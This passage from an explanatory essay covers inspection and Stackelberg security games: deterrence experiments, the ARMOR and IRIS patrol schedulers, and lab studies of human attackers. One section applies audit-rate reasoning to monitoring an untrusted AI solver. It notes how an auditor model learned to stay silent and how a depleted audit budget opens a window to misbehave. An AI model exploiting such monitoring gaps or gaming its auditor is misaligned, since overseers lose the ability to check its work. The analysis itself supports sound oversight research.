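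Risk aversion would not explain the fall in theft, because in equilibrium the amount of theft depends on the inspectors' payoffs. Those were the same under both punishments, unless inspectors cared how harshly a thief was treated. Rauhut and Junker suggest limited rationality instead. They simulated players who learn from experience and added randomness to their decisions. Without randomness, theft and inspection rose and fell around the predicted rates. When decisions were about half random, the simulation resembled the laboratory data. They chose that share to fit the data, and they acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the type of randomness, so their explanation is only plausible.

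The inspectors' mistakes probably mattered more than the thieves'. With a punishment of 25 points and inspection rates of 31% to 56%, the average penalty for a theft was between 8 and 14 points, while the gain was only 5. A perfectly rational thief would have stopped stealing. Severe punishment deterred people because the inspectors did not cut inspections as much as their own interest warranted.

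### An inspector who can commit

An inspector can also deliberately keep checking. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, let the inspector announce in advance its odds of inspecting. Only the inspector can lead in this way, because the other player has already promised to comply and cannot openly threaten to break that promise.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves that such an inspector should commit to the equilibrium rate or slightly more. With a temptation of 2 and a reward gap of 10, an audit rate of 21% makes a misaligned answer worth 0.1 less than an aligned one, so a solver that best-responds will always give aligned answers. Compared with the equilibrium, the company runs one more audit per hundred answers, and misaligned answers fall from 20% to zero. Penalties also regain the effect that Becker expected.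 If the reward gap is 20, any audit rate above 10% is enough to deter misaligned answers.

The party that bears the harm, here the company, should set and commit to the audit rate. von Stengel's result requires an inspector who prefers compliance. The auditor in the numerical example does not, because it gains 8 on every misaligned answer it checks and loses 2 on every aligned one. If it could set the rate, it would choose just under 20%. The solver would then always misbehave, and the auditor would gain almost 1.6 per answer. The title of Andreozzi's *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* (2004) points to a similar problem with paying inspectors more.

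The company then has to stick to its commitment. If the commitment works, every audit comes back clean, and cutting audits looks like an easy saving. Von Stengel points out that an inspector without the power to commit would respond to good behavior by not inspecting.

A fixed stock of inspections causes another difficulty if the offender can count them. The smallest case has two periods and one inspection. Suppose that a caught offender loses as much as a successful one gains, and that a caught violation does the inspector half the damage of a successful one. In equilibrium, the inspector checks the first period with probability 1/3 and otherwise saves the inspection for the second. The offender strikes in the first period with probability 2/3, and the inspector's expected loss is 2/3 of the damage from a successful violation. If the inspector commits to the same odds, the offender waits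 and strikes only if the inspection has been used. That happens one time in three, which halves the expected loss to 1/3. A company whose auditors use up their hours by mid-afternoon would give an untrusted model the same opportunity.

### Training both models at once

Agarwal and colleagues also trained two copies of a small Qwen2.5 coding model (7 billion parameters) on programming problems, one as a solver and the other as an auditor. The solver wrote a Python program or declined to answer. The auditor wrote one test that it expected the program to fail, or stayed silent. Separate tests determined whether the program was correct.

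Training ran for 80 rounds. In each round, the solver received 75 updates while the auditor stayed fixed, then the auditor received 75 while the solver stayed fixed. Between rounds, an automatic controller chose among eight sets of rewards, favoring those that had recently led to good outcomes. Because the game has no stable equilibrium for gradual learners to settle into, Agarwal and colleagues tried to hold the pair near a desirable combination by changing the rewards during training.

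The two models adapted to each other only through these updates. Agarwal and colleagues say that a model is "incentivized" toward a behavior only when training makes that behavior more probable, which they distinguish from the model consciously reasoning about rewards. The solver did not need to know that an auditor existed. After training fixes the weights, a solver of this kind would make the same errors at any audit rate, but a model that reasoned about being caught could change its behavior from one task to the next.

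The researchers counted a wrong program as a hallucination. On problems held out from training, wrong programs fell from 61.9% of the solver's outputs to 28.6%. Three comparison methods finished between 59.8% and 62.2%, so the solver's final rate was 52% lower than the best of them. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, its rate was 56.8%, which was 32% lower than the 84.0% for a solver and auditor trained with simple right-or-wrong rewards. Each method had only one training run, so luck may account for some of the difference.

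Part of the improvement came from declining to answer. On LiveCodeBench, the solver declined so often that it solved fewer problems overall than the version trained on right-or-wrong rewards. But the problems it declined were mostly ones it couldn't solve. When the researchers forced it to attempt them, it got 99% wrong, compared with 85% of all the problems. A solver trained alone with a small reward for declining was much less selective. It declined 97.5% of the held-out problems, which cut its hallucinations to 1% but made it almost useless.

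One of the comparison runs seems to show the paradox. It kept the same reasonable-looking rewards throughout, and by round 46 the auditor was staying silent 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues explain that once correct programs became common, the auditor had too little incentive to keep checking. This can't be the whole explanation, because about 60% of the solver's outputs on held-out problems were still wrong at the end. The auditor lost 2 points for an invalid test, earned 1 for a successful catch, and lost nothing for staying silent about a wrong program. If it was bad at writing tests, it may have learned that silence was safe.

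Agarwal and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a protocol meant to guard against either cause. A judge, such as a human or a more reliable evaluator, reviews every answer that the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. The models cannot see which answers were randomly selected, and both can lose reward when the judge finds an error that the auditor missed. This amounts to a commitment, since the auditor cannot reduce the random share by declining to flag answers.

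The share of answers that must be reviewed depends on the judge's accuracy. Suppose the judge condemns 80% of misaligned answers and mistakenly condemns 10% of aligned ones, the temptation is 2, the reward gap is 10, and the auditor flags nothing. Random review then deters misaligned answers only if it covers more than 2/(0.7 × 10), or about 29%, of answers. With a perfect judge, the threshold is 20%.

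## Airport checkpoints and air marshals

In August 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport (LAX) began using software to randomize their checks. They had too few officers to stop cars on every inbound road and too few bomb-sniffing dogs to patrol all eight terminals. According to a profile by Harvard's Mittal Institute (2022), the airport's chief of security telephoned Milind Tambe, a computer scientist then at the University of Southern California, to ask where to put the officers and dogs. Tambe's group wrote the program, ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes), which schedules both the checkpoints and the dog patrols.

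The old checkpoint schedules were easy to predict. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, report that the police ran one all-day checkpoint and moved it each day from road to road in a repeating order, without regard to which targets mattered most. Officers made some random changes to the cycle, but Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, found that no road had a checkpoint two days running, so anyone who passed one on Monday could be sure that road would be clear on Tuesday.

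In October 2009 the Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts undercover armed officers on flights, began a trial of IRIS (Intelligent Randomization In Scheduling), a similar system for international routes. In the review *AI for Social Impact* (2020), Perrault, Fang and colleagues, including Tambe, say they believe ARMOR was the first deployed use of game theory to recommend security operations. The LAX police used ARMOR for ten years, and the air marshals were still using IRIS in 2020.

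### The security game

Both systems solve a Stackelberg security game, in which the police or the air marshals move first as the defender. The defender has m guards for n targets, with m smaller than n. Each target i has four payoffs:

- D_c(i) and D_u(i), the defender's payoffs if the attacker strikes i while it is covered or uncovered
- A_c(i) and A_u(i), the attacker's payoffs in the same two cases

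If the defender covers target i with probability cᵢ, an attack there is worth, on average,

D(i) = cᵢ · D_c(i) + (1 − cᵢ) · D_u(i) to the defender, and

A(i) = cᵢ · A_c(i) + (1 − cᵢ) · A_u(i) to the attacker.

Whichever target is attacked, the defender always prefers that it be covered, and the attacker always prefers that it be uncovered. Jain and colleagues point out that the game need not be zero-sum, because even a captured attacker might value the publicity.

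The model also assumes that payoffs depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether a guard is there. If the attacker bombs terminal 1 while it is unguarded, it makes no difference whether the guard was in terminal 2 or terminal 3. This simplifies the calculation, because there are more than 17 trillion ways to place 10 guards among 100 targets, but the expected payoffs depend only on the 100 coverage probabilities, meaning the chance that each target is guarded.

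The solution that the software looks for is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. It consists of a coverage plan and a rule for how the attacker responds to any plan, and it satisfies three conditions:

1. Given the attacker's rule, no other plan would give the defender a higher payoff.
2. Given any plan, the attacker strikes a target with the highest A(i).
3. If several targets tie for the highest A(i), the attacker strikes the one that is best for the defender.

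Korzhyk and colleagues said that the benefits of commitment depend on the last condition. In *Game Theory for Security*, Tambe, Jain and colleagues also rely on a slight shift in coverage to satisfy it. The shift works if the attacker sees the coverage accurately and the defender knows the attacker's payoffs.

### One guard and two targets

A small game shows how the solution works. The defender has one guard and two targets with these payoffs:

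| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 5 | −3 | −4 | 4 |
| Target 2 | 10 | −7 | −1 | 2 |

Let c be the coverage of target 1, so that target 2 gets 1 − c. The attacker expects

A(1) = −4c + 4(1 − c) = 4 − 8c

A(2) = −1(1 − c) + 2c = −1 + 3c

The two are equal when 4 − 8c = −1 + 3c, so c = 5/11. The guard then spends 5/11 of the time at target 1 and 6/11 at target 2, and the attacker expects 4/11, or 0.36, from either. The defender is not indifferent:

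D(1) = 5 × 5/11 − 3 × 6/11 = 7/11 ≈ 0.64

D(2) = 10 × 6/11 − 7 × 5/11 = 25/11 ≈ 2.27

In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the attacker strikes target 2 and the defender gets 2.27. If the attacker breaks the tie the other way, the defender gets 0.64.

No value of c is better for the defender than 5/11. If c is below 5/11, the attacker strikes target 1 and the defender's payoff is 8c − 3, so the defender gains by raising c. If c is above 5/11, the attacker strikes target 2 and the defender's payoff is 10 − 17c, so the defender gains by lowering c.

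| Coverage of targets 1 and 2 | Attacker strikes | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Target 1 | −3 |
| 5/11 and 6/11 | Either | 2.27 or 0.64 |
| 0.46 and 0.54 | Target 2 | 2.18 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | Target 2 | 1.50 |
| 1 and 0 | Target 2 | −7 |

The plan with 0.46 and 0.54 is the slight shift that Tambe and colleagues have in mind. It lowers the defender's payoff by 0.09 and removes the tie. The example also shows why theorists do not assume that ties go against the defender. If they did, the defender would have no best plan, because the payoff would keep rising as c approached 5/11 from above but would fall to 0.64 at exactly 5/11.

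Guarding a target improves the defender's outcome from an attack there by 8 at target 1 and by 17 at target 2. A planner who assumed fixed attack rates would therefore leave the guard at target 2 permanently, unless more than 68% of past attacks had been on target 1. An attacker who noticed this would strike target 1, and the defender would get −3.

### Several kinds of attacker

The LAX police did not know who might attack the airport. Jain and colleagues give the example of a 20% chance of a well-financed, committed terrorist and an 80% chance of an amateur. ARMOR assigns each type of attacker its own payoffs and a prior probability. It then chooses the single coverage plan that maximizes the defender's average payoff, weighted by these probabilities, given how each type would respond to the plan.

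Suppose the game above has a second attacker type whose payoffs for the two targets are swapped, while the defender's payoffs are the same for both types. This attacker prefers target 1 until coverage of that target reaches 6/11. If the second type has a prior of 20%, the best plan is still to cover target 1 with probability 5/11, so the original type strikes target 2 and the new one strikes target 1. The defender's expected payoff is 0.8 × 2.27 + 0.2 × 0.64, or about 1.95. The best coverage stays at 5/11 until the prior passes 68%, then jumps to 6/11. A rough prior is often good enough, but near a threshold a small error can change the schedule.

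One way to find the best coverage is to solve for every combination of choices the adversary types could make, then compare the results. Four types choosing among eight terminals have 8⁴ = 4,096 possible combinations, and the number grows exponentially with the number of types. ARMOR instead used an algorithm called DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), which treats the types separately within a single optimization problem. It needs only one yes-or-no variable for each pairing of type and target, or 32 in this case.

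Tambe (2022), in *Game Theory and Security*, a set of lecture slides, gives the constraint that makes each attacker respond rationally. Written for type k, it is

0 ≤ Vₖ − Aₖ(i) ≤ (1 − qₖᵢ) · M

Here qₖᵢ is 1 if type k strikes target i and 0 otherwise, Vₖ is the highest payoff that type k can get, and M is a very large number. If qₖᵢ is 1, the right-hand side is zero, so target i must give the attacker its highest payoff. If qₖᵢ is 0, the right-hand side is so large that the constraint has no effect. A standard solver can then search for the coverage and the attackers' choices together, and can usually rule out most combinations without examining them.

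### Too many schedules to list

DOBSS could not handle the air marshals' problem. A marshal has to fly a tour that ends in the home city, with time to board and disembark, so the service can't choose the coverage of each flight separately. Tambe's slides give the example of 20 marshals and 1,000 flights, which allow about 10⁴¹ assignments, too many for any computer to store.

IRIS therefore used another algorithm, ASPEN, which builds the list as it goes. ASPEN starts with a few assignments and finds the best mixture of them. The solution also shows how much the defender would gain from a little more coverage of each flight. ASPEN uses these values to search for the legal assignment that would improve the mixture most, adds it to the list, and solves the game again. When no assignment would improve it, the mixture is the best possible across all legal assignments, including those never listed.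 In Tambe's example, about 1,000 assignments are enough, because the best mixture gives almost all of the others a probability of zero.

### Where the payoffs came from

Security officials supplied the numbers. For LAX, they provided confidential formulas that accounted for passenger loads, the cost of the infrastructure and the publicity an attacker would gain. Perrault and colleagues say the values ultimately depended on how many people an attack could kill, and drew on detailed data on passengers by time of day and part of the airport.

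The air marshals had too many flights for officials to score each one. A test with a week of real data included 2,571 flights, and four payoffs for each would have required 10,284 entries. Tambe's group instead asked officials to score attributes of flights, and the software combined those scores into a value for each flight. This took 114 entries, regardless of the number of flights.

Jain and colleagues say they based this scoring on threat, vulnerability and consequence, the formula whose use for terrorism Cox and the National Research Council had criticized. IRIS calculates the attacker's choice of flight rather than assuming it, which answers the main criticism. But if the threat score includes someone's guess about how likely an attack on that flight is, the payoffs still contain a fixed threat rate. The calculations are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it does. ARMOR has a similar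 problem, because police who expect an attack on a particular terminal can raise its payoff by hand.

The attacker's payoffs are the least certain. Jain and colleagues would have preferred to get them from the attackers, but relied on officials' estimates based on intelligence. In the two-target game, only these payoffs affect the coverage, since 5/11 comes from setting A(1) equal to A(2). If the attacker actually values an unguarded target 2 at 1 instead of 2, it will strike target 1 when coverage is 5/11, and the defender will get 0.64 instead of 2.27.

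Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that such games can be very sensitive to errors in the payoffs. To test ARMOR, they made successful attacks four times as bad for the defender. The schedules did not change with one checkpoint or three, and changed only slightly with two. This is weak evidence of robustness, because they did not vary the attacker's payoffs. They also varied the mix of two attacker types and found that ARMOR did better than uniform random checks with one, two or three checkpoints.

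### Judging a defense when attacks are rare

An airport can go for years without an attack whether or not its defenses work. Suppose that LAX would suffer a serious attack once every 20 years on average, and that ARMOR halves the rate. The chance of a decade without an attack is then 78% with ARMOR and 61% without it. The first figure is only about 1.3 times the second, so a quiet decade would be weak evidence that ARMOR works. A single attack would not settle the question either, because some attacks would still be expected at half the rate. In November 2013, a gunman killed a security officer at LAX while the police were still using ARMOR.

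Researchers cannot count the attacks that a defense deters, because nobody knows how many people would otherwise have tried. Taylor and colleagues write that switching ARMOR on and off to compare the results would be impractical at best and unethical at worst. Jain and colleagues add that attackers respond to what they have observed over a long period, so they would behave differently during such an experiment than under a permanent policy. In *Security Applications*, Pita, Bellamane and colleagues mention two further obstacles: police keep their own evaluations secret, and travel, politics and the number of planned attacks vary from year to year.

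Taylor and colleagues, who include Tambe, gathered several other kinds of evidence, starting with calculations inside the model. Jain and colleagues report similar calculations, in which the defender's average payoff over four sets of LAX payoffs was −1.47 with six dogs assigned uniformly at random and 1.11 with only three dogs assigned by the game. However, the test assumes the same attacker that the software used to compute its schedule, and the game's schedule is by definition the best possible against that attacker. The comparison therefore measures how much the schedule would help if the model is right, but doesn't test the model itself.

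Taylor and colleagues also used the model to check the assumption about ties. They averaged 161 trials for each number of dogs and found that the defender's payoff was similar whether ties were broken in the defender's favor, against the defender or at random.

A simulation by Jain and colleagues relied less on the assumption that the attacker calculates perfectly. They placed one checkpoint on one of five roads and let a simulated attacker look for patterns for up to 100 days before striking. ARMOR's schedule gave the defender a higher average payoff than either a fixed cycle or random checks that never used the same road two days in a row, both of which resembled the old practice. This result is easy to believe, since an attacker can exploit a repeating schedule just by recording where the checkpoints appear.

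ARMOR also did better than uniform random schedules in experiments, cited by Taylor and colleagues, in which paid volunteers played the attackers. Later systems replaced the assumption of a perfectly rational attacker with quantal response, a model in which people are more likely to choose better options but don't always choose the best one.

The airport's records are harder to interpret. In January 2009, officers at ARMOR's checkpoints found firearms in seven stops, including one with 16 handguns, four rifles, a pistol and an assault rifle. Police recorded 30 drug offenses at checkpoints in 2008, compared with four in the 15 months before ARMOR. These finds don't show that the drivers meant to attack the airport, although Taylor and colleagues suggest that police were catching "potential attackers" at a high rate.

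A larger budget had also let the police run several checkpoints a day instead of one, so they would have found more guns and drugs under almost any schedule. By January 2009 they had inspected 285,589 vehicles at ARMOR's checkpoints. A similar count for the earlier period would make it possible to compare finds per vehicle, but even that comparison would be ambiguous, because police would find fewer guns at a checkpoint that deterred people from bringing them.

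An assistant chief of the airport police told a congressional hearing that LAX was safer than it had been 18 months earlier, partly because of ARMOR, which a team of Israeli transport security specialists considered a key part of the airport's defenses. Officers could change the schedules but chose not to. Taylor and colleagues take this as a sign of confidence, though officers may also have accepted the schedules because editing them was more work.

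Tambe's group designed ticket-checking patrols for the Los Angeles Metro, where fare dodging happens often enough to count. Their original schedules failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers. The group revised the schedules to allow for interruptions, then compared them with an alternative over 21 days of patrols in 2013. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization (*Milind Tambe on game theory in security applications*), Tambe describes the alternative as uniform random scheduling plus officers' own information on the day. The game-theoretic schedules caught significantly more fare dodgers. This is the best field evidence of the group's methods on public transport, but it measures only how many offenders the patrols caught, and three weeks gave passengers little time to learn the new pattern and adjust.

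In the same interview, Tambe says that nobody can prove 100% security and that the right question is whether the software does better than human schedulers or a roll of the dice. Taylor and colleagues apply the same standard and find "strong evidence" for ARMOR over both. The standard is sensible because the police had to use some schedule, and those were the available alternatives. The case against the old cycle is strong, since ARMOR removed a pattern that anyone could have learned. The advantage over dice depends much more on the payoffs, because ARMOR's extra benefit comes from using them to decide which targets deserve more coverage.

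Taylor and colleagues also list what they had not measured, including the cost of ARMOR, any added delay for travelers, and deterrence. They suggest comparing the number of suspects stopped at checkpoints with the number caught by other methods over time, which would help separate the effect of the schedules from a general rise in crime or policing, but the airport considered those figures too sensitive to release. To model deterrence, Taylor and colleagues propose letting attackers choose a target other than LAX, and they would count that choice as a success for ARMOR. That may be reasonable for the airport police, but a national government would want to know where the attacker went.

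### The $100 million in savings

According to the Mittal Institute's profile, Tambe's security research has saved US agencies more than $100 million, but the profile gives no source. Tambe's slides from the same year list savings of $30 million from ARMOR and $35 million from PROTECT, a system for Coast Guard patrols, and mention a larger benefit from IRIS. The slides refer to "cost-benefit papers".

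These numbers closely match a report by von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*. It summarizes 25 benefit-cost analyses of research funded by DHS, with these results for the three systems:

| System | Cost | Median estimate of net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | $1.1 million | $29.0 million |
| PROTECT | $0.7 million | $35.5 million |
| IRIS | $1.8 million | $529.8 million |

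This is probably where the claim comes from. ARMOR and PROTECT together account for less than $65 million, so the total exceeds $100 million only when IRIS is included.

"Savings" is a misleading word for most of it. Von Winterfeldt and colleagues use ARMOR as an example of cost savings, but they classify PROTECT's benefit as reduced vulnerability, which is an estimate of what extra safety is worth. Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020), in *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies*, explain that they can value a relative increase in security without knowing how secure the airport or flight was to begin with, if they make a "rationality assumption". Presumably this means that the government already buys security up to the point where another dollar buys a dollar's worth of protection. Software that makes the same marshals 10% more effective is then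 worth about what the government would have paid for 10% more protection. The air marshal program is expensive, which probably explains why the figure for IRIS is so high.

Such a method cannot show that the government was paying a sensible price. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart used figures for LAX to argue that extra airport security may cost more than it is worth because the chance of dying in an airport attack is so small, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enhanced airport security may waste money, study says* (2014). If they are right, valuing IRIS or ARMOR by what agencies spend exaggerates the benefit. The calculation also needs an estimate of how much more effective the software made the patrols, and no one has measured that against real attackers. Farrow and von Winterfeldt acknowledge large uncertainties about risk reduction and try to bound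 them by varying their assumptions.

The estimates are not independent either. Von Winterfeldt and colleagues work with CREATE, a DHS-funded research center at the University of Southern California, and CREATE (2025) says it developed ARMOR. DHS had asked the center what return the department was getting on its research spending, and the center found that benefits exceeded costs in all 25 selected projects. Peer reviewers judged the analyses favorably, but von Winterfeldt and colleagues say that benefits are the hardest part to estimate and that it is also difficult to establish how well an agency performed before it had the new tool.

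The software's costs are much more certain and are a better reason to buy it. ARMOR cost about $1 million, so it didn't have to prevent much harm to be worth buying for an airport that had been moving one checkpoint around in a repeating order.

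## Laboratory experiments with human attackers

A strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the attacker picks the target with the highest expected payoff, even if it leads by only a hundredth of a point. Few people calculate that precisely. Tambe's group, which had built ARMOR on this assumption, tested it by paying people to attack computed guard schedules in a game. Most of the experiments used three guards and eight doors or gates, modeled on the eight terminals at LAX. Players chose one door after seeing how many points they would gain at each if it was unguarded and lose if it was guarded, usually along with the probability of a guard. Researchers could repeat this game thousands of times, unlike real attacks.

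### The quantal response formula

The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey brought quantal response into game theory in 1995. In this model, people make a mistake less often the more it would cost them. If A(i) is the attacker's expected payoff from target i, the probability of an attack there is

qᵢ = exp(λ · A(i)) / Σⱼ exp(λ · A(j))

The rationality parameter, λ, runs from 0, where the attacker chooses at random, to infinity, where the attacker always picks the best target. With two targets, the odds of choosing one over the other depend only on λ times the difference between their payoffs.

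In the airport section's two-target game, the defender could break the tie by covering target 1 with probability 0.46 and target 2 with probability 0.54. The attacker then expects 0.32 from target 1 and 0.38 from target 2. The defender gets 0.68 if the attacker chooses target 1 and 2.18 if the attacker chooses target 2.

| λ | Chance of an attack on target 2 | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
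| 0 | 50% | 1.43 |
| 0.76 | 51% | 1.45 |
| 10 | 65% | 1.65 |
| 100 | 99.8% | 2.18 |

The value 0.76 comes from an early experiment with people. At that value, a target worth 3 points more than another is about ten times as likely to be attacked, but a lead of 0.06 points makes almost no difference. The slight shift in coverage meant to send the attacker to target 2 therefore fails nearly half the time. In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to the standard argument about ties. They prove that an attacker that follows this formula attacks almost equal targets almost equally often, so a tiny adjustment cannot steer it.

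Rahman and colleagues also found, in simulated attacks on a computer network, that a moderately confused attacker did more damage than either a random or a perfect one. The two-target game has the same pattern. The defender's best payoff is 3.50 against a random attacker, 1.46 against a moderately confused one (λ = 0.76) and 2.27 against a perfect one. A random attacker often wastes its attack on a well-guarded target, and the defender can steer a perfect attacker toward the target the defender prefers. A moderately confused attacker avoids the worst options but is hard to steer.

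The value of λ depends on the units of the payoffs. If an experimenter multiplied every payoff by ten and people made the same choices, the estimate of λ would be a tenth as large.

### Limited observation and anchoring

*Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) reports the first of these experiments, in which 218 people played 2,960 games in total. The players, mostly engineering students in the main experiment, tried to steal treasure from behind one of eight doors while three pirates stood guard. They started with $8 and gained or lost 15 cents per point. Some saw no guard placements before choosing, some saw 5 or 20, and some saw the exact probabilities.

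The researchers suspected that people who had seen little of the schedule would assume the guards were spread evenly, and would be slow to abandon that assumption. Psychologists call this anchoring. If x is the true probability of a guard placement and there are n possible placements, the player perceives

x′ = α · (1/n) + (1 − α) · x

where α is the weight on the initial assumption. An even spread of three guards over eight doors puts a guard at each door 37.5% of the time. With α = 0.5, a door that is really guarded 80% of the time therefore seems to be guarded about 59% of the time.

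Their algorithm, COBRA, combined this formula with a margin for error, ε. It treated any door whose perceived payoff was within 2.5 points of the best as a possible choice, which usually left three or four doors. It then maximized the defender's payoff if the player chose whichever of those doors was worst for the defender.

ARMOR's algorithm, DOBSS, did badly in some of the games. In one set of payoffs, it predicted that the defender would average 0.39. When players knew the exact probabilities, the defender averaged −2.19, because only one player in eight chose a door that was as good for the defender as predicted. A version of COBRA averaged −0.33 in the same condition. Players who had seen no placements behaved much as if the guards were spread evenly. COBRA with α = 1 took advantage of this by concentrating the guards on the doors such a player would choose, and it did significantly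 better than DOBSS in three of the four sets of payoffs.

The researchers designed those three sets so that small mistakes by the player would hurt the defender, so the results show that the standard plan can fail badly, but not how often it would. In one of the three, DOBSS did significantly better than every alternative when players knew the probabilities. COBRA did better than DOBSS there only after the researchers chose a new α and recruited 40 more players. The fourth set was zero-sum, so any mistake by the player could only help the defender, and allowing a margin for error had no benefit.

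The explanation for anchoring is also incomplete. Players who know the exact probabilities don't need to guess, so α should be zero, but intermediate values often worked better. Pita and colleagues suggest that people may struggle to reason about a complicated schedule even when they can see it. In that case, α measures this difficulty as well as a lack of observations.

### Prospect theory and quantal response

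Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, extended work they had presented in 2011. They compared two accounts of how people choose when they know the probabilities. One was quantal response. The other was prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979. It replaces both parts of an expected value. People overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones:

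π(x) = x^γ / (x^γ + (1 − x)^γ)^(1/γ)

They also feel losses more strongly than gains. With the usual estimates, a gain of C points feels like C^0.88, and a loss of C points feels like −2.25 · C^0.88.

At one gate in the experiment, which was guarded 59% of the time, an attacker gained 8 points if there was no guard and lost 3 if there was one. The expected value of attacking it is 0.41 × 8 − 0.59 × 3 = 1.51. With γ = 0.64, prospect theory gives it a value of about −0.5, because the possible loss counts for more than twice its size. A player who values gates this way might choose one with a lower expected value and a smaller penalty instead. Prospect theory still predicts a single choice, while quantal response gives every gate some chance of being attacked.

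The researchers recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Eighty players faced 35 combinations of payoffs and schedules, and their choices gave an estimate of λ = 0.55, compared with 0.76 from earlier data by Pita and colleagues. A separate group then played 70 combinations of seven sets of payoffs and ten schedules, with 80 to 91 people on each.

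Schedules based on quantal response did significantly better than prospect-theory schedules with the usual estimates in all seven sets of payoffs, better than DOBSS in six, and better than COBRA in five. The choice between 0.55 and 0.76 made little difference. COBRA's weakness was its fixed margin. In one set of payoffs, it left a gate almost unguarded because an attacker could gain only 1 point there and could lose 10, which put the gate outside the margin. About 10% of players chose it anyway, and the defender lost 6 points whenever they succeeded.

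Quantal response was much better than DOBSS at predicting how choices would spread over all eight gates, which a defender needs to know to divide three guards among them. It was no better at picking out the most popular gate. On new data, 67% of players chose a gate other than the one it rated most likely, the same share as for DOBSS. The Coast Guard had already adopted quantal response for patrols in Boston harbor in 2011.

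Yang and colleagues noticed that players tended to choose the least guarded gate even when its expected value was poor. They added a bonus for that gate to the formula and tested the resulting guard schedules on 80 people with four new sets of payoffs. The new schedules did significantly better in the two sets where an attack on the least guarded gate meant a large loss for the defender, and about the same in the other two.

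### Limiting the loss without predicting the mistake

A defender can also prepare for mistakes without modeling them. Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed an algorithm called MATCH, which limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker departs from its best choice. Let A* and D* be the two sides' expected payoffs if the attacker chooses its best target. For every other target j that is not fully covered, MATCH requires

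D* − D(j) ≤ β · (A* − A(j))

With β = 1, a mistake that lowers the attacker's payoff by half a point can lower the defender's by no more than half a point. Among the schedules that satisfy this rule, MATCH picks the one with the highest D*. Setting β to 0 gives the same worst-case guarantee as planning for the most damaging attack, and a very large β gives the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

In the two-target game with β = 1, MATCH divides the guard's time equally. The attacker then expects 0 from target 1 and 0.5 from target 2, and the defender expects 1.0 and 1.5, so if the attacker mistakenly chooses target 1, each side loses half a point. This protection against mistakes lowers the defender's payoff against a perfect attacker to 1.50, compared with 2.18 from the slight shift.

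The researchers compared MATCH with quantal response on 363 people and 104 sets of payoffs, far more than anyone had tried before. In the 100 new sets, MATCH did significantly better in 42, quantal response did significantly better in 6, and the other 52 showed no significant difference. Each set had only 25 to 42 players, which may have been too few to detect real differences in some of those 52. MATCH also computed its schedules much faster.

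Part of the problem was that the quantal response formula described these players poorly. A statistical test rejected its predictions in 83 of the 100 sets. The researchers then estimated λ separately for 15 sets in which MATCH had won, and the values ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. They tested schedules based on these new estimates with 41 people. MATCH still did significantly better in 8 sets, and there was no significant difference in the other 7. Choosing only sets that MATCH had won biased the test against quantal response, but the spread in λ is still a serious problem. All the payoffs were on the same scale, so if λ reflected a stable trait of the players, its values should have been similar across sets.

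### Features instead of expected values

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, argued that the fault lay in the expected value, not in the idea of modeling people. Multiplying eight pairs of payoffs by eight pairs of probabilities is hard work for a few cents. They proposed that players instead add up the features they can see:

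Û(i) = w₁ · cᵢ + w₂ · Rᵢ + w₃ · Pᵢ

Here cᵢ is the coverage of target i, Rᵢ is the attacker's reward if the target is unguarded, and Pᵢ is the penalty, a negative number, if it is guarded. The probability of an attack on target i is proportional to exp(Û(i)). This model is called subjective utility quantal response, or SUQR. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the weights on cᵢ, Rᵢ and Pᵢ as −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15, using data from 33 people playing ten games.

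With these weights, raising a target's coverage by 10 percentage points has the same effect as cutting its reward by 2.7 points, however large the reward and penalty are. In an expected-value model, extra coverage matters more when they are large. On 100 sets of payoffs not used for fitting, SUQR's predictions passed the test in 51%, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response. A version that also included the defender's rewards and penalties did no better, at 44%.

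Altogether, 547 people played 11,102 games. The table gives the number of payoff sets in which each side did significantly better, starting with the earlier comparison.

| Model-based schedule | Opponent and players | Model better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response | MATCH, online workers | 6 | 52 | 42 |
| SUQR | MATCH, online workers | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| SUQR | Improved MATCH, online workers | 5 | 14 | 3 |
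| SUQR | MATCH, intelligence experts | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| SUQR, old weights | MATCH, online workers, 24 targets | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| SUQR, new weights | MATCH, online workers, 24 targets | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The improved version of MATCH, which measured the attacker's mistakes in subjective utility instead of expected value and used SUQR to choose β, nearly closed the gap. Adding subjective utility alone made MATCH significantly better in 11 sets and worse in 3. A good description of the players therefore seems to have mattered more than whether the defender used it to predict their mistakes or to limit the damage from them.

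The two-target game shows why neither approach is always better. The table gives the defender's payoff from three plans against three attackers. The SUQR column is only an illustration because its weights come from games with eight targets.

| Coverage of target 1 | Quantal response, λ = 0.76 | Perfect attacker | SUQR attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44, best against λ = 0.76 | 1.46 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
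| 0.46, the slight shift | 1.45 | 2.18 | 1.06 |
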